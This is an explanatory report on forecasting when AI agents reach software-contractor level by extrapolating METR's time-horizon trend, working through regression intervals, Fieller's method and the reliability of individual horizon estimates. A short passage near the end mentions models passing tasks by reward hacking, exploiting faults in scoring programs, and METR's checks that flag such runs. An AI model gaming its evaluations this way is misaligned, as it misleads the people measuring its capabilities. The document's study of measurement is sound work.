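# Forecasting when AI agents reach the level of a software contractor from one year of exponential data

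## What is being extrapolated, and towards what?

Trend extrapolation means measuring a quantity at several dates, fitting a curve to the measurements and extending the curve into the future. The best-known curve of this kind in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's chart shows the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same tasks. An agent is a language model running inside a program (a scaffold) that lets it execute commands, edit files and keep working over many steps.

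The points on the chart have risen roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when agents could do the work of a software contractor. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's Law, the observation about computer chips that guided the industry for decades. It also describes Wall Street investors searching the chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up.

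### Exponential growth on a log scale

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the quantity stands at H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it has reached

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the bottom for most of its length and then shoots up, so the early points are unreadable. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns it into

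log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line. A logarithmic scale makes the same conversion on the chart's axis. Equal distances stand for equal multiplications, and the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. The slope of the line is 1/D, in doublings per month, so a line that climbs two doublings a year has a doubling time of six months. (With natural logarithms the slope b comes out in different units, and D = 0.693/b.)

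Small differences in slope make a large difference over a long extrapolation. If the doubling time is D months, the growth factor over a year is 2^(12/D). A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, as calculated in the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, while 3.6 months means about ten times. After two years, the faster curve is more than nine times as high as the slower one.

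Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius, so "AI is improving exponentially" has no clear meaning until someone names the measure. METR's finding concerns only one measure, the time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Once models can solve nearly all the tasks (benchmark saturation), researchers build a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with scores on the old one. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, this means the scores can't be used to plot a long-term trend. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed putting easy and hard tests on a single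 scale by rating every task in human time, the time a skilled person takes to do it.

The first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 ran from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. A 56-minute task was to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and write a script that applies them. An eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

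To get the human times, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The team collected over 800 timed attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the human time themselves for 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

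AI agents then tried the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. Success falls fairly regularly as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short account of the same study, gives this regularity as the reason task length is helpful for understanding capability.

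For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success drops as tasks get longer.

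The 80% time horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve, not measured separately. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t, with natural logarithms, gives h × e^(−1.386/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a β of about 0.86 gives a ratio of five. An agent with that β and a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours, and would still complete one in five of the tasks that take a person 50 hours. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

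A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can still be much more reliable on some tasks of that length than on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current values, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

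In the last stage, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight trend line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months. Using the 80% horizons, they got 204 days.

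### Where the line stands

The landmark values below give a sense of how far AI agents have progressed. Most come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from the Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
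| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Faster, Please! |

Two rows are enough to estimate a rough doubling time. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from four minutes to 720, a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings. The releases were 35 months apart, so each doubling took a little under five months. A regression uses all the points, so its estimate depends less on the first and last.

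That matters because individual time horizon estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also change when the tasks do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite, TH1.1, and got somewhat different numbers, though mostly within the earlier intervals. The doubling time is more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

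METR's newest results, from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

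### From a line to a date

A forecaster who wants a date has to choose a threshold, the value of the horizon that will stand for contractor level. The crossing date is when the curve reaches it. Writing T for the threshold and putting H(t) = T into the growth equation gives T = H₀ × 2^(t/D). Dividing by H₀ and taking base-2 logarithms then gives

waiting time = D × log₂(T / H₀)

In words, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go.

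Forecasters most often use a threshold of one work-month, or 167 hours, taken from Kwa and colleagues, who gave two reasons for it. Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the task would exceed human performance at things like writing large software applications. A month is also about when new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce economic value, so an agent with that horizon might learn the background to a job as they do.

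A work-month of 167 hours is about 10.4 times the 16-hour value for Claude Mythos Preview, so reaching it takes about 3.4 doublings. That is about 12 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 24 months with the older figure of seven. Counted from a release in early 2026, the work-month arrives in early 2027 or early 2028, depending on which doubling time holds.

The waiting time is proportional to D, so a 30% error in the doubling time produces a 30% error in the wait. The threshold sits inside a logarithm, so doubling it adds only one doubling time. Uncertainty about whether 167 hours is the right number therefore matters less, though large changes still count. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Reaching the work-month at 80% reliability would therefore take about 5.4 doublings, or 19 months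 at the fast rate and 38 at the slow one.

H₀ can be either the newest model's own horizon or the height of the fitted line on that date, and the two often differ. OpenAI's o3, the newest model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. From that starting point, 6.5 doublings of 207 days reach the work-month around the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 lay above the long-run line. A model that sets a record is rather likely to be one whose measurement came out high by chance, and a forecast that starts from it includes that error.

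### What "contractor level" means

A contractor-level agent is an AI agent that can take over a well-briefed software job from a skilled freelancer and return work the client would accept. Contractors are a natural benchmark for METR's series because they supplied most of its human times. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer with little or no background in the project could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on a few of METR's in-house coding tasks, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings on METR's scale, so a threshold in hours means little unless the forecaster specifies whether the hours are a contractor's or a maintainer's.

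The 167-hour threshold doesn't follow from the definition, because freelance jobs vary in length. Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks in their suite that could be standalone paid projects take about an hour, and that eight-hour tasks are already valuable projects. GPT-6 Astra has already roughly reached a threshold of one 40-hour week on METR's tasks.

A client may reject work that passes an automatic check, and the field has no agreed test for client acceptance. The measures that researchers do have give lower results than the time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 35% of in-house research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its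 employees. A crossing date on METR's chart is therefore a forecast of a benchmark result, and applying it to contractors requires a further argument that connects the two.

### Why forecasters reach for the last year

The wait scales with the doubling time, so most of the argument is about which period of data to use to estimate that doubling time. Many forecasters favour the most recent year, for decent reasons.

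One reason to extrapolate from only the last year of data is that the longer series mixes very different models. It starts with GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph and whose two-second horizon comes from single-step questions. For GPT-3, METR tested a later substitute because OpenAI no longer offered the original. Today's leading models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If these methods changed the pace of progress, a trend line that starts in 2019 averages the current pace with one that no longer applies. The last year's models share the current methods and are also closest in time to the models that come next.

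Recent data influence careful forecasters. In August 2025 Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 would take 15 months at the 2025 rate and 23 at the historical rate. Early in 2026 Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, started from a leading horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median guess to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. A month or so later, she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

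Using only the newest data leaves few points to fit, since a one-year series often holds between four and ten models. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 2024 and early 2025 alone, the forecast date for the work-month moved from mid-2029 to around 2027. They had low confidence in that line because it was based on only seven leading models.

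## How precisely does a line through one year of points fix the growth rate and the date?

A few points are enough to estimate a doubling time and a crossing date, but with only one year of data, the regression's margin of error for both is large. A line fitted to five models from 2025 that METR tested gives a doubling time of 3.9 months, but the data are compatible with anything from 2.5 to 8.5 months. The line could reach a work-month at any time from late 2026 to late 2029.

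### The slope and its standard error

Suppose there are n models. For each one, x is the release date in days and y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in minutes. Ordinary least squares gives the slope

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the logarithms, and the fitted line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ). The slope b is in doublings per day, so 1/b is the doubling time in days. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average, so it is larger when the releases are more spread out in time.

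Real points lie somewhat above or below the line. The typical size of these gaps, the residual scatter, is

s = √(sum of squared gaps / (n − 2))

The divisor is n − 2 because a line has two adjustable numbers, a slope and a height. Any two points lie exactly on some line, so they carry no information about scatter, and only the third point and those after it do. The standard error of the slope is then

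SE(b) = s / √Sxx

A 95% confidence interval runs from b − t × SE(b) to b + t × SE(b). With plenty of data, the multiplier t is 1.96. With few data, s is a rough estimate and may be too small by chance, so Student's t distribution gives a larger multiplier. For a straight line, it is 2.31 with ten points, 3.18 with five, 4.30 with four and 12.7 with three.

### Five models from 2025

The example uses the TH1.1 values that METR published in January 2026. The fit and its intervals are this report's own calculations, not METR's. According to its page of current values, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation (a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme) in March 2026. This affected its measurements, so newer figures for the same models can differ from those used here.

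| Model | Release date | Days from average date | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | −115 | 60 | 5.907 | 70 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | −64 | 121 | 6.919 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | −28 | 101 | 6.658 | 117 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | +49 | 214 | 7.741 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | +158 | 320 | 8.322 | 350 |

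The average release date is 19 June 2025 and the average logarithm is 7.109. The squares of the numbers in the third column add up to Sxx = 45,470, whose square root is 213 days. The numerator of the slope formula is 385.7, so b = 385.7 / 45,470 = 0.00848 doublings a day. The doubling time is 1/b = 118 days, or 3.9 months.

The squared gaps between the points and the line add up to 0.284. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives s = 0.308 doublings, so a typical model is off the line by a factor of about 1.24, which is a good fit by the standards of AI benchmarks. The standard error of the slope is 0.308 / 213 = 0.00144, and multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 0.00460. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.00389 to 0.01308 doublings a day, which corresponds to doubling times from 257 days (8.5 months) down to 76 days (2.5 months).

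The horizon could be growing by anywhere from 2.7 to 27 times a year. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at ten times a year and reported a doubling time of about three months for 2025 models alone, without an uncertainty interval. Both ten times a year and the older rate the post compared it with, 3.3 times a year, are well within the range.

At the 95% level, these five points can't separate a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one. They do lean towards the faster rate, because seven months is near the edge of the range. A 90% interval runs from 2.8 to 6.5 months and excludes it. A 95% interval would also exclude it if calculated incorrectly with the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, which gives a range of 2.9 to 5.8 months. A forecaster who made that mistake would conclude that the old trend had ended, even though five points are too few to justify that multiplier.

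### Why the span counts for more than the number of points

The standard error has √Sxx in the denominator, and Sxx grows with the square of the span. If the same five models had come out over 18 months instead of nine, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, every deviation in the third column would double and the standard error would halve. The interval for the doubling time would narrow to 3.0 to 5.3 months.

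Adding models without lengthening the span narrows the interval more slowly. Sxx grows only in proportion to the number of models, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. In very short series, extra points also lower the t multiplier, so going from five models to ten on the same dates would narrow the interval about as much as doubling the span. Most of that added benefit is gone by ten points. Going from ten to 20 would narrow the interval by about a third, whereas doubling the span would still halve it.

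Models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors, so a year with many models also provides less independent information than it would if their errors were unrelated.

In a one-year series, the fitted growth rate depends mostly on the oldest and newest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 together account for 84% of Sxx, while Claude Opus 4, released close to the average date, accounts for less than 2%. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. Moving only that point to the bottom of its interval lengthens the doubling time to 6.2 months, and moving it to the top shortens it to 2.6 months. Doing the same with Claude Opus 4, whose interval is 58 to 170 minutes, only moves the doubling time between 3.7 and 4.1 months.

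### What a high R-squared leaves out

Charts of this kind often include an R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. It is 0.92 for the five models, but a high value is less reassuring when there are so few points. A line through any two points has an R-squared of exactly 1, and the value for three or four points is often high for much the same reason.

R-squared and the number of points together determine the margin of error on the slope. As a fraction of the slope itself, the margin is

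t × √( (1 − R²) / ((n − 2) × R²) )

The table applies this formula to series of different lengths that all have the same R-squared of 0.92.

| Number of points | t multiplier | 95% margin on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | ±375% |
| 4 | 4.30 | ±90% |
| 5 | 3.18 | ±54% |
| 7 | 2.57 | ±34% |
| 10 | 2.31 | ±24% |
| 20 | 2.10 | ±15% |

With three points, an R-squared of 0.92 doesn't even establish that the horizon is growing.

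R-squared also depends on how wide a range of x the data cover. A commenter from METR made this point under the post *How to game the METR plot*, about a different regression, of success on task length. If every task in the suite took a person 47 minutes, task length could explain none of the differences in success and R-squared would be zero, even if longer tasks were harder. Likewise, as a steadily rising series covers more years, R-squared gets closer to 1 even if the scatter around the line stays the same.

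Neither the number on the chart nor the tightness of the points around the line takes account of how far ahead the forecaster wants to look. The standard error of the line's height at a date d days from the average is

s × √( 1/n + d²/Sxx )

For the five models, the fitted line's standard error is 0.14 doublings at the average date and 1.06 doublings in the middle of June 2027, 729 days later. Multiplying the later figure by the t multiplier gives a margin of 3.4 doublings either way. The line passes through 167 hours on that date, but its 95% range runs from 16 hours (two days of work) to about 1,700 hours (most of a working year).

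### From the slope to a date

Regression usually predicts y at a chosen x, but forecasting a crossing date means estimating the x (the date) at which the line reaches a fixed y (the threshold). Statisticians call this inverse prediction or calibration. *investr* (Greenwell and Schubert Kabban, 2014) describes general software for such problems, and one of its examples estimates the true amount of arsenic in a water sample from a field test reading.

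The central estimate for the crossing date is mid-June 2027. A work-month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, whose base-2 logarithm is 13.291. That is 6.181 doublings above the average point. At 0.00848 doublings a day, the line takes 729 days to rise that far, counting from 19 June 2025.

For the interval, the standard approach is Fieller's method, after the British statistician Edgar Fieller. It collects every date at which the threshold lies within the line's 95% range. At dates that are too early, even the top of the range is below 167 hours, and at dates that are too late, even the bottom is above it. The earliest and latest dates that survive are the ends of the interval. They are the two solutions of a quadratic equation, and for a threshold known exactly the formula in Greenwell and Schubert Kabban can be rearranged as

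x̄ + [ d ± (t × s / b) × √( d²/Sxx + (1 − g)/n ) ] / (1 − g)

where d is now the 729 days from the average date to the central estimate, and

g = (t × SE(b) / b)²

The quantity g is the square of the slope's relative margin of error. For the five models the margin is 54% of the slope, so g is 0.29 and 1 − g is 0.71. The term t × s / b is 115.5 days, and the square root comes to 3.44. Multiplying these gives 397 days, and the two ends are

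- (729 − 397) / 0.71, or about 469 days after 19 June 2025, which is the start of October 2026
- (729 + 397) / 0.71, or about 1,594 days after it, which is the end of October 2029

The 95% interval for the crossing date is therefore about October 2026 to October 2029. The start of that interval has already passed, and Kinniment and colleagues have since evaluated later models that can be used to test the line.

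Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty in the slope. Under the square root, d²/Sxx is 11.7, while the term for the line's height is 0.14. As a check, dividing the 6.181 doublings by the two ends of the slope interval gives 473 and 1,591 days, each within four days of the corresponding end of Fieller's interval.

The interval is for the line, and any one model will fall somewhat above or below it. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban also give an interval for a single new observation, the counterpart of a prediction interval. For one model with a measured horizon of 167 hours, this version extends only 17 days further at each end. This far from the data, the scatter of individual models adds little uncertainty compared with the unknown growth rate.

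### Why the interval leans towards late dates

The interval starts eight and a half months before the central estimate and ends more than 28 months after it.

The interval for the wait is lopsided because the wait equals the number of doublings divided by the slope. The margin on the slope is plus or minus 0.00460, or 54%. Raising the slope by that much cuts the wait from 729 days to 473, while lowering it by the same amount lengthens the wait to 1,591. As the slope approaches zero the wait grows without limit, but a steeper slope can never bring the wait below zero. Intervals for doubling times are lopsided for the same reason, since a doubling time is one divided by a slope. Published intervals sometimes have this shape. For example, *Think Fast* (2026), which studies the horizons of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning first, gives a doubling time of 319 days in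 one variant, with an interval from 155 to 612.

Forecasters who give a date "plus or minus" some number of months lose this asymmetry. They usually get that number from the delta method, which treats the crossing date as changing in proportion to small errors in the slope. This amounts to setting g to zero in the Fieller formula. For the five models, the result is plus or minus 13 months, from May 2026 to July 2028. Both ends are too early, the late end by 15 months and the early end by several months. When the slope is well determined, the delta and Fieller methods give nearly the same answer. In the arsenic example, which has 32 water samples, they agree to about the third decimal place.

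At the other extreme, once g reaches 1, the interval has no finite late end. The margin on the slope is then as large as the slope itself, so the data don't exclude a flat line, which would never reach the threshold. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban advise against using the interval in that case, and their software returns an error or an infinite range. They also point out that the estimated crossing point has no finite mean or variance under this model. Forecasters therefore can't get an "expected" crossing date by averaging over all the slopes the data allow, and are better off quoting a median and a range.

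### The same fit without Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 scored 101 minutes in May 2025, five weeks after o3 scored 121. A forecaster who tracks only the best model available at each date would leave Claude Opus 4 out, but including it is also reasonable.

The results that usually appear on a chart hardly change with four models. The doubling time is 120 days instead of 118, the crossing date moves by about a week to late June 2027, and R-squared rises from 0.92 to 0.93.

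| | Five models | Without Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.9 months | 4.0 months |
| 95% interval | 2.5 to 8.5 months | 2.2 to 22.6 months |
| R-squared | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| g | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Crossing date for 167 hours | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| 95% interval | October 2026 to October 2029 | July 2026 to December 2036 |

Removing Claude Opus 4 moves the late end by seven years, even though that model contributed almost nothing to the slope, because it helped to estimate the scatter. Fitting the line uses two degrees of freedom, so five points leave three for estimating the scatter and four points leave two. The margin on the slope widens from 54% to 83%, mostly because the t multiplier rises from 3.18 to 4.30 and partly because the estimated scatter rises from 0.31 to 0.34 doublings. That brings g to 0.68, so the Fieller formula divides by 0.32 instead of 0.71.

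The refit shows that the late end of a one-year interval is very poorly determined, since a defensible decision about a single model can move it by more than the whole width of the original interval. This doesn't make 2036 a likely date. The very late dates come from slopes at the bottom edge of the interval, and a doubling time of 22 months would be far slower than anything in METR's record. A forecaster who knows the longer history has good grounds for discounting so slow a rate, but those grounds come from outside the year's data.

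### What longer series buy, and what the formulas assume

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted the same kind of line to METR's leading models since 2023. They found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154, and a work-month crossing in September 2027. Their 90% range for the date is April 2027 to February 2028, or ten months. The 90% range for the five 2025 models is November 2026 to October 2028, or almost two years. The two central dates are only three months apart, so using the longer series mainly narrows the range. That narrower range depends on the assumption that one growth rate has held since 2023, which people who fit only the last year doubt.

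The two ranges also come from different methods. Malo and colleagues used a bootstrap, redrawing the set of models at random many times and refitting the line to each redrawn set. They note that this leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. For their headline interval of 166 to 240 days around the 207-day doubling time, Kwa and colleagues instead redrew the tasks and the attempts and kept the models fixed. Their interval therefore covers how the result might vary with other tasks of the same kind, but not the scatter of models around the trend. For the period since 2024, METR's January 2026 comparison lists a doubling time of 89 days with no interval.

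The Fieller intervals above are valid only if the models' errors are independent, roughly normal and equally large throughout. The errors are certainly not fully independent. Kwa and colleagues found that they are highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all of them together. A shift common to all the models does not change the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon. But errors that neighbouring models share, and that drift over the year, tilt the line and make the calculated interval too narrow.

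The calculation also assumes that the true path is a straight line on the log scale from 2025 to the crossing date. It treats 167 hours as an exact threshold, although a contractor-level agent might need a much longer or shorter horizon. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty about the date to future changes in the trend and to the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, and the formula includes neither.

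## How reliable are the individual points?

The regression on the five 2025 models used each time horizon as given and estimated the error from the scatter around the line. That scatter would not show whether every horizon was too high by the same factor, or whether the overstatement grew steadily as horizons lengthened. METR's measurements could have both problems, and for its strongest models a defensible change in the analysis can cut the published horizon by almost half.

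### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the task suite

METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 extends 1.3 doublings below the 12-hour estimate and 2.5 above it. With a doubling time of four months, the interval spans about 15 months of progress. Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that this jump contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating. David Rein of METR replied on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

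The upper end is so high because of saturation. A model's successes give a lower bound on its horizon, and its failures on longer tasks give an upper bound. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to limit the estimate from above. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its page of current values that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. Mythos Preview's estimate is right at that limit.

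METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that redraws the tasks and attempts, so they show how much a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), a research note for METR, describes this as the largest source of uncertainty. But the bootstrap treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as correct, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from errors in either.

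### Few long tasks, and hardly any with a human time

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people successfully completing only five of these, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The first suite had 14 such tasks, and adding more lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The first suite also had few tasks in the range that the leading models of 2025 were passing through. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It never succeeded on tasks of two to four hours, but there were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. The logistic curve was fitted to both groups and put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes. One or two more solved tasks would have raised it considerably.

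The post also noted that the topics of these tasks are public. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers have other reasons to do. One of the 2025 paper's authors disagreed with parts of the post but ranked the limited number and range of tasks among the measure's biggest problems.

Repeating each task several times does little to fix this. If attempts were independent, METR's standard type of model would predict that in about 60% of AI-task pairs, the AI would succeed on every attempt or fail on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the actual share was 83%, so once an AI has solved a task, its later attempts add little information.

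### The choice of success curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a small technical setting that had skewed its horizon estimates. The fitting procedure had subtracted a penalty proportional to β², the square of the curve's steepness, which made every curve somewhat too flat. A flatter curve crosses 50% too early for a weak model and too late for a strong one. According to Barry, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

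Even without the penalty, the curves tend to be too flat. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts about ten times as heavily in the fit as one where it predicts 50%, so these failures flatten the whole curve. The suite also has no tasks over 30 hours, where failures would lower the curve, so the 50% point shifts toward longer tasks.

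Barry tested this by counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. That can only improve Opus 4.6's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. He then tried other curves, including some with thicker tails and some that assume no formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

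To compare the curves, he predicted each model's results on task families he had left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, but several others performed about as well as METR's own. The data therefore give no strong reason to prefer the 12-hour figure to a lower one.

The exponential trend itself doesn't depend on fitting a logistic curve. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee fitted straight lines to the success rates instead and still found exponential growth, though with very wide error bars.

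### Public tasks, scaffolds and cheating

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always solved one that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and on another the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop illustrates how far a few tasks can move a horizon.

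The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on its old tasks with both. The horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in their scores, so some of the movement is chance. Still, the changes for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 0.3 and 0.4 doublings, about as far as the typical 2025 model lies from the fitted line.

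A model can also pass a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program (reward hacking). METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary. When it built TH1.1, it also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to cheat on. A missed cheat distorts the estimates most when it occurs on one of the longest tasks, because the horizons of the newest models depend on so few of them.

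### Noise in the human times

People differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. Barry calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise, but most of the long tasks have no attempts to average.

Errors in the estimated task lengths push the newest horizons upwards. Overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest in the suite, so overestimates are more common there than among shorter tasks. A model that solves a task estimated at 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours even if a typical professional would need eight.

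Barry estimated the size of the effect with a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended that relationship backwards to guess what the horizons would be with no noise. The table gives his results for Opus 4.6 alongside the other variations.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
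| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard fit with noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

These values all lie within METR's interval but below the published estimate. Barry warns against relying on the corrected figures because he can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

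### What an equal step on the log scale means

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs with item-response theory, a statistical method used for many school exams. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates from the same answers. They replaced METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data. One version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

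The resulting curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On task families not used in the fit, both versions predicted success better than the logistic curve with a common steepness on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

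The flat stretch, where extra minutes add little difficulty, is a small problem for a one-year series from 2025 because all five models had horizons of about an hour or more. It matters more for comparisons with earlier years. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes and o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes, so much of the apparent progress between them took place within that stretch.

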